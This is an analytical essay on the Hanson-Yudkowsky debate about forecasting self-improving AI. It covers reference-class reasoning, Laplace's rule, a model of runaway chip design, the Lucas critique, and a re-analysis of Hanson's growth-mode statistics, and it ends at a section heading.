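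Even if every premise holds, the argument doesn't show that anyone can do better by reasoning about causes. Yudkowsky also believed that people can, but that claim needs separate support. Phaecrinon admits that in some cases there may be "nothing to be done at all" with either view.

### Which method to trust, and when

In the dialogue and in comments on Hanson's post that week, Yudkowsky wrote that precise causal models leave the least uncertainty, followed by statistics of similar cases and then imprecise causal reasoning. Phaecrinon also gives forecasters a sign for recognising each situation.

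| Method | Where it works best | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise inside view | People understand every part exactly, though the whole is new | They routinely predict results in advance with great precision | The first Moon landing |
| Outside view | Many people have attempted the same kind of task, but nobody can calculate the details | Predictions are imprecise and usually too optimistic | Textbooks, Christmas shopping |
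| Weak inside view | The process is new, but people know something about how it works | People who reason from resemblance can't agree on what it resembles | Minds that improve their own hardware |

Phaecrinon calls the outside view of a textbook a "Straightforward Problem", the inside view of a strange new process a "Difficult Problem", and argument from surface resemblance a "Hopeless Problem". Where many similar cases exist, he ranks the weak inside view below the outside view, as Yudkowsky does.

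*Model Combination and Adjustment*, a 2013 LessWrong post, quotes Yudkowsky's statement of his method for forecasting "new things under the Sun". The forecaster pictures the causal process and draws conclusions only where the support is lopsided. In practice, this means asking what caused a past pattern, which of those causes the new situation would change, and whether nearly everything known about the change points in the same direction. If it does, the forecaster predicts that direction. If the considerations are mixed, the forecaster makes no prediction. Phaecrinon warns that even judging whether the support is lopsided strains a person's rationality.

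Yudkowsky claims that one advantage of causal reasoning is that people can make progress on their disagreements. Two people who disagree about an internal process can look for evidence about it, but if one says that life is like sleep and the other that it is like a candle, they have nothing to test. He admitted in 2013 that people also come up with different causal models that each finds obvious, but said he at least had some idea how to check the models' simplicity and fit with the evidence. When two people chose different reference classes, he found that each ended up "taking my reference class and going home".

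The signs for precise causal models and for the outside view both concern how well people have predicted similar things before, so a forecaster who relies on them is taking an outside view of the methods. Precise engineering passes this test easily, and the outside view passes it for essays and building projects. The sign for the weak inside view shows only that people can't agree on a comparison, which doesn't mean that reasoning about causes will do any better. The weak inside view has no comparable record. When Plato challenges Phaecrinon on how well such thinking has done historically, Phaecrinon replies that engineers build first prototypes this way, then concedes that these engineers understand their parts very precisely.

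### Balls from one barrel

Phaecrinon tells Plato that calling several things "cyclical processes" doesn't make them random samples from "a great Barrel of Cyclical Processes". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* uses the same barrel image to explain why the outside view works for homework.

Yudkowsky suggested dropping the labels "inside view" and "outside view" and writing down what the forecaster actually knows. For homework, this is a list of more than 150 cases, each with a student's predicted and actual finishing times. The forecaster may not know exactly what delays students, but has reason to think that roughly the same causes operate each time. A new assignment is then like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. For AI, the list consists of a few growth rates from very different periods. He asked how records of student homework could show that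 a forecaster should accept an estimate from those growth rates and disregard arguments about how a self-improving AI works internally.

Yudkowsky now required only "pretty much blind draws from the same big barrel", a looser standard than the coin flips of 2005. This is close to what statisticians call exchangeability, the assumption that a set of cases could be reordered without changing what one would expect of them. Balls drawn from a barrel of unknown contents are exchangeable but not independent for the person drawing, since each red ball is a reason to expect more red ones.

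A formula by the mathematician Laplace shows how much a forecast depends on the barrel assumption. Suppose every proportion of red balls seems equally likely at the start, and then *n* balls in a row come out red. The chance that the next is red is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 157 red balls that is about 99.4%, and after only four it is still 83%. Four cases can therefore support a fairly confident forecast if the next case comes from the same barrel. The small number of past growth jumps weakens Hanson's forecast, but doubt about whether AI belongs in the same barrel can weaken it much more.

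Yudkowsky also suggested, as a rough test, that a new case belongs with the old ones if it differs from them no more than they differ from one another. This test helps Hanson because his cases vary so widely. Essays by one student are so alike that a small change could put a new task outside the class, but animal brains and steam engines have very little in common, so finding one regularity in both is some evidence that it can hold across large differences. By this test, AI would have to differ from farming and industry by more than those already differ from the evolution of brains to fall outside Hanson's class. Yudkowsky believed that it would, but the test alone doesn't establish that.

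### A test for surface patterns

Yudkowsky often called Hanson's comparisons "surface" analogies. When Hanson asked what he meant, Yudkowsky replied in November 2008 that he becomes suspicious when someone extends a pattern in results past a change in the causes that produced it, without describing those causes. He thought it was reasonable to extend the growth of computing speed from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips, but not to a time when superhuman minds design them.

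The test doesn't imply that economics is shallow. When Hanson complained under *The Outside View's Domain* that Yudkowsky was dismissing his concepts, Yudkowsky replied that the principles were deep for analysing human economies, but he objected to applying them to an economy after humans. He wrote that a deep principle combined with a surface analogy is still only a surface analogy.

Applying the test requires some knowledge of the causes, and that knowledge may be wrong, so a similarity that seems deep at one time can look superficial later. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that sleep and death would have looked more alike to an ancient Greek than to people who know some neuroscience. Both involve a loss of consciousness, which the Greeks could not explain, so Plato might reasonably have thought he had found a shared cause.

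### Moore's law and the researchers who run on chips

Yudkowsky's favourite case for the test is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles at regular intervals. He recalled asking Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating technology trends, about a graph that showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on one steady curve. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the curve past the point where there were minds with a billion times as much computing power as a human brain.

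Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going. He seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the designers became better at improving them. Yudkowsky dated the reply to 2001 and stressed that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and might since have changed his mind. He objected that Kurzweil was treating the curve as the primary fact and expecting the minds to adapt to it. In Yudkowsky's view, the 18-month doubling time reflected how long engineers took to solve each problem, so faster engineers should produce a faster curve.

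He then worked out the simplest version of this idea. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and now suppose the researchers themselves run on computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months' worth of thinking in 9 months. The one after that takes 4.5 months, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + ... = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite.

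The paper also has a version in which researchers speed up continuously, without waiting for a full doubling. Let *x* be the total thinking time the researchers have accumulated, and suppose chip speed is e^*x*. Human researchers accumulate thinking time at a constant rate, so *x* = *t* and speed grows exponentially, as Moore's law describes. Researchers who run on the chips accumulate it at a rate equal to the current chip speed:

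d*x*/d*t* = e^*x*

The solution is *x* = −ln(*c* − *t*), where the constant *c* depends on the starting speed. Chip speed is 1/(*c* − *t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches *c*. If the doubling time starts at 18 months, *c* is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. Speed would double after 13 months, quadruple after 19.5, and reach eight times its starting value after about 23. It goes to infinity ten months sooner than in the step-by-step sum because the researchers benefit from each improvement immediately.

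Yudkowsky warned against taking any of this literally. He said we might not believe the dates, or even that the curve would have this shape before it reached physical limits. He claimed only that progress with researchers running on chips should be substantially faster than the old trend. In the same paper he noted that one version of the trend, for the speed of a single processor on one task at a time, had already broken down in 2004.

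The sum depends on every doubling taking the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, researchers who think twice as fast after each doubling would need 18 months, then 13.5, then about 10 and so on, for a total of 72 months. That is still an explosion, but a slower one. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, every step lasts 18 months and the old Moore's law continues indefinitely, as Kurzweil suggested. If it takes three times as much, progress slows down. These figures also assume that nothing else, such as building factories or waiting for experiments, holds the researchers up.

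Yudkowsky argued against the steeper cases. If the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to prevent an explosion, he wrote, human engineers should have made less than exponential progress, but their progress was exponential. His argument is correct if annual human research stays constant, but he noted in the same paper that Intel had spent exponentially more money and researcher-hours on each generation of chips. An industry that keeps doubling its research effort can sustain exponential progress even if each doubling of speed takes twice as much research as the last.

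So it matters how fast effort grew, and his evidence on this was better. He reported that computing power had doubled in less time than the investment behind it. This means research per doubling rose by less than a factor of two each time, which puts chips on the accelerating side of the line. In a footnote he credited Carl Shulman with observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people. If the relationship between research and chip speed stayed the same, faster researchers would speed up the trend. But this conclusion depends on a measured ratio as well as on the idea that thinking causes progress, and a different ratio would have reversed it.

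He also imagined a sceptic who objects that nobody can measure "difficulty" or "knowledge", whereas transistors are easy to count. He replied with an extreme case. Neurons fire roughly 2 to 200 times per second, and nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thought that thinking could in principle go a million times faster. Minds at that speed would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and would get through all the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip. But the case doesn't show how much faster the design would go, and such minds would still have to wait for physical steps such as heating a furnace.

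### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky connected this argument to an established one in economics. In the United States, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. It seemed that a government could accept more of one to get less of the other. In 1976, when both were high, the economist Robert Lucas explained why this didn't work. The curve came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped doing so in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted.

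Suppose, for example, that workers expect prices to rise by 2% and accept pay rises to match. If prices rise by 5% instead, labour becomes cheaper for employers, who hire more people, so unemployment falls as inflation rises. The next year, workers expect 5% inflation and ask for pay rises to match. Labour is no longer cheaper, so unemployment returns to its earlier level, with inflation now at 5%. The old statistics were accurate, but they described how people behaved under a policy that was no longer in place.

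Lucas argued more broadly that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should start from what the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the technology available, and work out from there how people will act. Economists call these foundations a model's microfoundations. For Moore's law, Yudkowsky treated the speed of researchers as what changes and the difficulty of improving chips as what stays the same. He thought the outside view leads forecasters to rely on curves that anyone can measure, while the Lucas critique leads them to look for descriptions deep enough to remain true when minds get faster or better.

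The comparison supports Yudkowsky on one point, that a relationship can hold for a long time and fail as soon as someone changes the conditions behind it, and that more data from the old conditions won't reveal this in advance. But Lucas's critique doesn't guarantee that a model with microfoundations will forecast better, because the modeller must still identify the stable quantities correctly. Economists could at least check theirs against many countries and policies, whereas Yudkowsky could only assume that the difficulty of improving chips would not depend on who was designing them.

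The same approach led him to reject the search for a single law of returns to intelligence. His 2013 paper lists very different growth curves. A chess program's rating rises linearly as its computing power grows exponentially. World economic output grows roughly exponentially. Human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*. Someone could pick whichever curve suited their view of AI and call it the precedent. Yudkowsky said that the curves were all true at once, and that nature had not picked each one at random. He wanted a causal model compatible with all of them. For chess, this model would describe how playing strength depends on computing power and on the time engineers spend improving the program.

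### When one shared property does imply another

The day after the dialogue, Yudkowsky stated his third premise in its most general form, that no law requires two things sharing one property to share any other. This is logically correct, but people routinely make reliable inferences from one case to another, and a paper from two decades earlier gives a precise account of when such inferences are justified.

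Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), wanted to program computers to draw analogies only when the analogies are justified. In their first example, John and Bob both own 1982 Ford Mustangs with the same design and engine type. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's is red, that is no reason to think Bob's is red. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity can't explain why one inference is better. Similarly, a person who has examined one red robin can expect the next to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have the same scratch on its beak.

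Davies and Russell explained the difference by what the reasoner already knows. The make, model, design, engine, year and condition of a car determine its value, but they don't determine its colour. The authors called such a piece of knowledge a determination rule. Write F for the set of determining features and G for the property one wants to predict. The rule is then:

for all *x* and *y*, if F(*x*) = F(*y*), then G(*x*) = G(*y*)

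If any two cars that agree in F also agree in G, the inference from John's car to Bob's is logically valid. Bob can't work out his car's value from this rule alone. He also needs to know what John's car is worth. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies, 1988) makes the same point with children's clothes. If two children resemble each other in the right ways, one child's shirt size is a good guide to the other's, but no amount of resemblance shows that both are called Skippy.

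A simpler version covers yes-or-no properties, where either everything with property P has property Q or nothing with P does. Davies gave the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, where either every car leaving San Francisco pays a toll or none does, so a driver can find out which by watching one car. To infer from sleep to death, Plato needs it to be true that either all opposites come from each other or none do. Waking does come from sleep, but a lit candle doesn't come from a burnt-out one. The candle is therefore a counterexample to the rule Plato needs, and not just a rival analogy.

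A forecaster who wants to apply a growth rate from past transitions to AI would need a determination rule too. She would have to know a set of features such that any two transitions sharing them speed up growth by roughly the same amount, and that the AI transition shares those features with the transition to farming or industry. She wouldn't need to know the size of the next jump or have a full theory of economic growth, because she could take the number from the past cases.

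Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute can then be seen as a disagreement about which features belong on the list. If the list includes the speed and design of the minds that do the inventing, self-improving AI doesn't match any past transition, and we can't infer anything about it from them. If the list contains only features that AI would leave unchanged, such as how an economy reinvests what it produces, the inference might be sound. The rule would still need evidence from elsewhere, because four past jumps give only six pairs to compare, and it's doubtful that any two jumps share enough features to test it.

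Determination rules also show that Yudkowsky's condition is a little too strict. Davies and Russell list examples in which the known feature doesn't cause the predicted one. A zip code determines an address's state but doesn't cause the building to be there. Symptoms are a guide to a disease, though the disease causes the symptoms. Nationality determines native language, with a few exceptions, though nobody could predict a whole language's grammar and vocabulary from facts about the country. Shared causes often explain why an inference from one case to another works, and they are often the best reason to expect it to, but the forecaster only needs to know that the link between the features is reliable.

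Yudkowsky came close to saying this. He allowed that things alike in some ways are often alike in others, and added that by the time we can rely on a resemblance, we generally have some idea why it holds. That idea could be a full causal model or just a well-tested rule about which features matter. A causal model would satisfy Yudkowsky, while a well-tested rule looks more like the strict definition of the outside view, which requires demonstrable predictive power.

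### A limit or a matter of degree

Phaecrinon treats Yudkowsky's condition as a matter of degree, not a sharp boundary between where the outside view works and where it fails. Someone who has watched many people sleep can expect a stranger to sleep about eight hours, he says, but should be less sure about a cat and much less sure about anything as remote as death. Plato agrees that the estimate gets worse, but says that a bad estimate can still be the best one available. If you have only ever seen humans sleep, you may as well start from that when guessing how long a cat sleeps.

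Laplace's barrel lets us put a number on this. After four red balls, the chance that the next is red is 83%, provided that it comes from the same barrel. Suppose there's only an even chance of that, and we know nothing about the other barrel, so the chance of red from it is 50%. The overall chance of red is then half of 83% plus half of 50%, or about 67%. If the chance of the same barrel is one in ten, the result is about 53%. The old cases gradually lose their influence as doubt about the barrel grows. Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes a similar idea, a statistical counterpart to determination called "uniformity".

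A forecaster who thinks this way can use Hanson's growth statistics without sharing his confidence in them. She would keep his estimate as one possibility and spread the rest of her probability widely. This fits Yudkowsky's objection in 2013 that predictions of a doubling time between a month and a year for the next growth mode were too specific for what anyone knew. He then admitted that this came close to saying "I don't know, so you can't know either!", and that such arguments are suspect.

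The condition can also hold for one question about AI and not another. A commenter under *The Outside View's Domain* separated how powerful AI could become from how much progress any small team would make towards it. The commenter thought the outside view suited the second question better and implied "very little" progress. Small teams have often attempted hard technical problems, and the reasons they fail are familiar. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to think an AI project would avoid running late.

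In 2013 he also conceded that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data, and that they leave a lot of room for error when their quantities can't be observed directly. He said this didn't make reference classes a good solution, or even the best available, but these difficulties do weaken any claim that causal reasoning is the better choice. His own method gave no date or growth rate, so for many purposes it couldn't replace Hanson's forecast even if it got the direction right.

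The dialogue ends with Plato suggesting that perhaps two people who argue about internal causes will only agree on something foolish, and would have done better to trust an outside view, even one that another outside view contradicts. In November 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to know what had happened in past cases where a surface trend and a lopsided causal argument led to different predictions, but that he found it hard to think of one.

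## How Hanson forecast the next growth transition

Hanson based his forecast on a statistical description of the world economy over the past two million years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he told a mailing list that within about 50 years the economy might move to a faster growth mode, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. He explained the method in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fits the same history in two ways.

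| Growth mode | Doubling time in a simple sum | Doubling time in the fit Hanson preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farmers | 860 years | 909 years |
| An unnamed middle mode | 58 years | (none) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

### Where the doubling times come from

Nobody recorded world output before the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated earlier output from population, because for most of history people lived close to subsistence and more output mainly meant more people. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced the figures before 10,000 BC, which all came from one source that was already forty years old. Hanson's figures, based partly on genetic evidence, put the population at about 10,000 two million years ago and at half a million around 750,000 BC.

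We can check the hunters' doubling time from population figures. According to IEEE Spectrum, the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million during the hunting era. That is a factor of 400, or about 8.6 doublings. Over two million years, this gives one doubling roughly every 230,000 years.

The brain figure comes from fossils. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and relative brain size, meaning brain size divided by body volume to the power 2/3, doubled about every 50 million. The combined growth rate is 1/50 + (2/3)/70, or about 1/34, so brain size doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson admitted that brain size isn't obviously a kind of world product. He included it because he thought economic growth could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

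### Joining the modes

The simpler fit adds four terms together, each doubling at its own steady rate:

world product = A × 2^(*t*/230,000) + B × 2^(*t*/860) + C × 2^(*t*/58) + D × 2^(*t*/15)

Here *t* is time in years, and A to D set the starting size of each term. All four modes exist from the beginning, but the fast ones start far too small to notice. Suppose a sector that doubles every 15 years is a thousandth the size of an old economy that doubles every 860 years. The sector needs about ten doublings to catch up, which takes roughly 150 years, and soon afterwards the whole economy doubles about every 15 years.

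This sum matched the data with an average error of 1.8%, but Hanson couldn't say what the 58-year mode represented. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the switch from farming to industry too abrupt. He therefore tried the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to combine inputs:

combined output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

In this formula *x* is the old mode, *y* is the new one, and a larger *a* makes the switch between them more sudden. When *a* is 1 the formula is a plain sum, and when *a* is near 0 the switch is very gradual. The best fit needed only three modes after brains, with *a* = 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson interpreted these values to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

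Under the CES formula, the growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates. At the midpoint of a transition the weights are equal, so the economy grows at about half its eventual rate. The fit puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, so it can give industry a doubling time of 6.3 years even though the economy was actually doubling in about 15. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, doubted that industry could keep up a 6.3-year doubling time, since the Dow Jones share index had taken about 15 to 20 years to double until the 1990s. Hanson (2000) replied in the same thread that the economy was still in mid-transition.

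Growth since then supports Finney. With Hanson's numbers, the CES formula implies that the world economy doubled about every 13 years in the early 2000s, and so grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It only doubled, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). De Long's preferred series also allows for better products, by a factor of four since 1800, but at that pace the allowance adds only about a fifth of a doubling in 19 years. The simple sum implies growth of about 2.4-fold, which is closer.

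The simple sum had also done better in one of Hanson's own tests. He refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much world product would grow by 2000. The sum predicted a factor of 35 and the CES fit a factor of 22, while the actual factor was 37. He still preferred the CES fit, which had 8.5% less squared error on the full series and no unexplained mode.

### From past speed-ups to the next one

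Hanson assumed that another transition is possible and that its size comes from "the same constant-in-time distributions" as the earlier ones. In the CES fit, hunters grew about 150 times as fast as brains, farmers about 250 times as fast as hunters, and industry about 145 times as fast as farmers. If the next mode repeats one of those speed-ups, the economy would double in 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

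His other fit, the sum, gives a much less precise forecast because its 58-year mode splits the industrial speed-up into two small ones, of about 15 and 4 times. If the next speed-up matched one of the four in this fit, the new doubling time would be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. People usually quote figures that mix the two fits. For example, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* lists Hanson's past doubling times from the sum, as 34 million, 230,000, 860 and then 58 to 15 years, but his forecast of one to two weeks comes from the CES fit.

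The 2008 forecast of a doubling time of a week to a month has a similar problem. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson based it on a 60- to 250-fold speed-up from the current doubling time of about 15 years, but that gives about three weeks to three months (22 to 91 days). Starting from a 6-year doubling time gives 9 to 37 days, which is much closer to his forecast, so he was probably using the eventual industrial rate from the CES fit.

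He also wrote that if the transition were as gradual as the industrial one, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years it might have grown a million-fold, which is about 20 doublings.

The method gives much weaker answers about the date. Hanson counted how many times the economy doubled in each earlier mode and estimated when the industrial mode would reach the same number. In the 2000 paper, the estimates range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the fit, the earlier mode and the way of counting doublings. Three of those dates had already passed when he wrote. Hanson used "overdue" in his 2008 post to mean that the economy had already doubled ten times in the industrial mode, compared with nine times in the hunting mode and seven in the farming mode. If the industrial mode lasts for 16 doublings, as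 brain growth did, the next transition would come around 2075.

### An interval from three ratios

Hanson published a range of sample values but no statistical interval. His figures are enough to calculate one, and doing so shows how much the precision depends on his choices.

Take the rounded doubling times of 34 million, 230,000 and 860 years, with 6 years for industry. The speed-ups are:

- from brains to hunters, 34,000,000 ÷ 230,000 ≈ 148
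- from hunters to farmers, 230,000 ÷ 860 ≈ 267
- from farmers to industry, 860 ÷ 6 ≈ 143

Because these are multiples, the right average is the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which is about 178. Six years divided by 178 is about 12 days.

For the interval, convert the ratios to base-10 logarithms: 2.170, 2.427 and 2.156. Their mean is 2.251 and their standard deviation 0.153. If the logarithms come from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

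mean ± 4.303 × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/3)

The multiplier is 4.303 instead of the usual 1.96 because three cases give only a poor estimate of how much the ratios vary. The result is 2.251 ± 0.759, so the next speed-up could be up to 5.7 times larger or smaller than 178. The interval for the next doubling time is about 2 to 70 days.

Replacing 6 years with the observed 15 lowers the last ratio to 57 and raises the central estimate to about 42 days, with an interval from about one day to more than five years. The table adds two other reasonable ways of counting the transitions.

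| Modes counted | Speed-ups | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains, hunters, farmers, industry at 6 years | 148, 267, 143 | 12 days | 2 to 70 days |
| The same, with industry at 15 years | 148, 267, 57 | 42 days | 1 day to 5 years |
| The same, with the 58-year mode as well | 148, 267, 15, 4 | 141 days | 3 hours to 440 years |
| Hunters, farmers, industry at 6 years | 267, 143 | 11 days | 17 minutes to 29 years |

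Leaving out animal brains barely changes the central estimate but makes the interval too wide to be useful. The forecast therefore looks precise only because brains, the least economic item on the list, happen to fit the pattern. Counting the 58-year mode weakens the forecast even more, although that mode belongs to the model that has predicted growth better since 1900.

There is also a simple reason why the central estimate is so stable. When we multiply the ratios together, the middle doubling times cancel out:

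(34,000,000 ÷ 230,000) × (230,000 ÷ 860) × (860 ÷ 6) = 34,000,000 ÷ 6

So the estimate depends only on the oldest figure, the newest figure and the number of steps between them. Errors in the hunters' and farmers' figures affect the width of the interval but not its centre.

### When the interval means something

The calculation assumes exchangeability, which here means treating the last three speed-ups and the next one as random draws from the same distribution. We can then make a forecast without assuming that distribution is normal. The next speed-up is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last among the four, so it has a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the past three. If the industrial economy doubles every 6 years, that range corresponds to a new doubling time of 8 to 15 days. If it doubles every 15 years, the range is 20 to 96 days. There is also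 a 25% chance that the next speed-up will be smaller than all three past ones.

The 95% figure is meaningful only if exchangeability holds. The formula would also give an interval for the three weight ratios between a mouse, a dog, a horse and a whale, but that interval wouldn't help predict the ratio between a whale and a ship. Someone who gives even odds that AI belongs with the earlier transitions is guaranteed only 47.5% coverage. Whether AI belongs with them depends mostly on causes, which the growth data don't record.

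The interval is also conditional on a transition happening, so it leaves out the possibility that growth stays at its present rate or slows down. Hanson allowed that the economy might be approaching limits that rule out faster modes. His cases are on the list because they were enormous accelerations, so they are evidence about the next enormous acceleration but not about the next important technology. Most important technologies leave the growth rate much as it was, and Hanson wrote that computers and other famous inventions left little trace in the growth figures.

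The series allows two small tests of the assumption. A forecaster who knew only the speed-up from brains to hunters would have expected farmers to double about every 1,550 years, and the fitted figure is 860. Knowing the first two speed-ups, she would have expected industry to double every 4.3 years, when the fitted figure is 6 and the observed figure is 15. These are good forecasts, given that each doubling time had just fallen by a factor of a hundred or more. But she would have needed to know what counted as a mode, and Hanson worked that out after seeing the whole series.

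### How good the early data are

Between March and April 2000, Hanson revised his prehistoric population figures, which changed his list of growth modes. The March version, whose tables Finney quoted, had two early modes in the CES fit, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The speed-ups between its four modes were about 11, 143 and 144. In April, Hanson announced the revision on the same mailing list. It had one hunting mode instead of two, and he said that each mode had grown over a hundred times faster than the last if one also counted brains. The new population figures had better support than the old ones, but a handful of guesses about how many people lived hundreds of thousands of years ago still determined how many cases were in the class and how regular they looked.

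The farming figures have similar problems. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined several data sets on premodern growth and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the estimates that the economist Michael Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in a book. De Long used the same population estimates as Kremer for the period after 10,000 BC, and Hanson took them from De Long.

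Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's post, thought estimates of the population in AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would ruin any estimate of how growth changed around that date. He also thought doubling times of around 2,000 years were possible for the ten thousand years before it. If the doubling time in the farming era was 2,000 years instead of 860, Hanson's central estimate would stay at 12 days, but the interval would widen from 2–70 days to between about 19 hours and six and a half months.

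In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson proposed a test of his model for the period before farming. He noted that many scholars believed in a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. His model does not allow for one, because it treats the whole forager era as a single mode with fairly smooth growth. He then quoted a report in *Science* that hunters in South Africa had made stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages. According to the report, many archaeologists now thought that apparent revolutions often reflected gaps in the archaeological record.

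The finds are evidence against an extra transition that would not have fit the series. But spear points and settlements are poor measures of population or economic growth, and we would also expect gradual change if growth had been speeding up continuously, with no separate modes. The post also changed the model somewhat. In the new version, growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, and the change to farming was about as smooth as the change to industry. In the 2000 fit, the switch to farming is sharp. With *a* at 2.4, growth goes from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to the new rate in about 2,400 years.

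The same post has a later and looser version of the forecast, in which the economy will switch "within a century or so" to doubling every month or faster, with the change taking no more than five years. One reader complained that this was hardly a prediction, because most people would have forgotten it by 2130. The reader preferred another of Hanson's papers, which models machine intelligence directly and gives a doubling time of 18 months. That is far outside the 2-to-70-day interval but well inside the interval based on 15 years.

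### One accelerating curve instead of several modes

Some economists and others who have studied the same history see a single acceleration, which began slowly and never stopped. In Roodman's version, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is world output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output goes to infinity at a definite date. Kremer's work on population supported a *B* of about 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to size, a pattern often called hyperbolic.

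Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, which means each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Ignoring random shocks, the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, ending around 2060. Roodman's model, which includes random shocks and uses the whole series, gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it might either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He didn't expect output to actually become infinite.

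An older forecast of this kind shows why Hanson was careful. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year.

Hanson tested a hyperbola in 2000 and rejected it. The best-fitting hyperbola went to infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.8% for his four exponentials. However, his models have eight parameters and a simple hyperbola has three, so his models should fit better even if history contains no growth modes. Christiano made this objection to the three-exponential model and added that the model fits terribly since 1500, the period with the best data.

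In a comment under Garfinkel's post, Roodman raised a more technical objection, that Hanson and nearly everyone else in the field never say what their errors should look like if the model is true. Without that, any curve "fits", because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses. If a model is right, its errors should be unrelated to one another, and runs of errors in the same direction suggest that its shape is wrong. Hanson reports that his main errors come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, long enough to produce such runs.

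Roodman's curve has trouble by the same standard. Fitted to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820. Roodman accepted that growth might be better described as episodic. Garfinkel went further, and found almost nothing to suggest that the industrial acceleration continued a long hyperbolic trend. He thought a one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well. He called Hanson's exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but thought it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough upper limit. If he is right, there is only one well-measured speed-up, and we can't tell from one ratio how much such ratios vary.

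The choice between steps and a smooth curve matters less in the long run than it might seem, because Hanson's reasoning also leads to a singularity if extended, as Roodman pointed out. If the economy doubled every 12 days, ten doublings would take four months, and another 178-fold speed-up would then cut the doubling time to under two hours. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the sequence within a few decades at most.

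Whether growth follows a smooth curve or comes in steps affects how we interpret present growth. On Roodman's curve, growth should be speeding up now, so the steady or slowing growth of recent decades is evidence against it. If growth comes in steps, steady growth is normal until the next step. Ege Erdil (2022) drew this conclusion in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus that models economic history as a few sudden transitions with random waits between them. He found that the first signs of past transitions appeared less than half the economy's doubling time beforehand. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so we should expect less than ten years' warning, and seeing no signs today shouldn't change our estimate of the chance of a transition this century.

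Erdil's model also weakens Hanson's claim that a transition may be overdue. It draws the waits between transitions from an exponential distribution, under which a long wait doesn't bring the next transition any closer. One commenter under the LessWrong copy of the essay preferred Kremer's single curve because it needs fewer assumptions, and because Kremer had tested it by checking whether, among societies cut off from one another, those that started with more people made faster technical progress. Hanson's modes have had no comparable test, since there is only one world economy to fit them to.

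## Whether self-improving AI shares causes with past growth transitions

Growth figures measure how fast an economy grew but not why, so they can't show whether self-improving AI shares causes with the transitions to farming and industry. Hanson, Yudkowsky and economists who study where new ideas come from have all offered views on the causes of growth, and researchers have recently begun to measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

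### What Hanson thought drove the transitions

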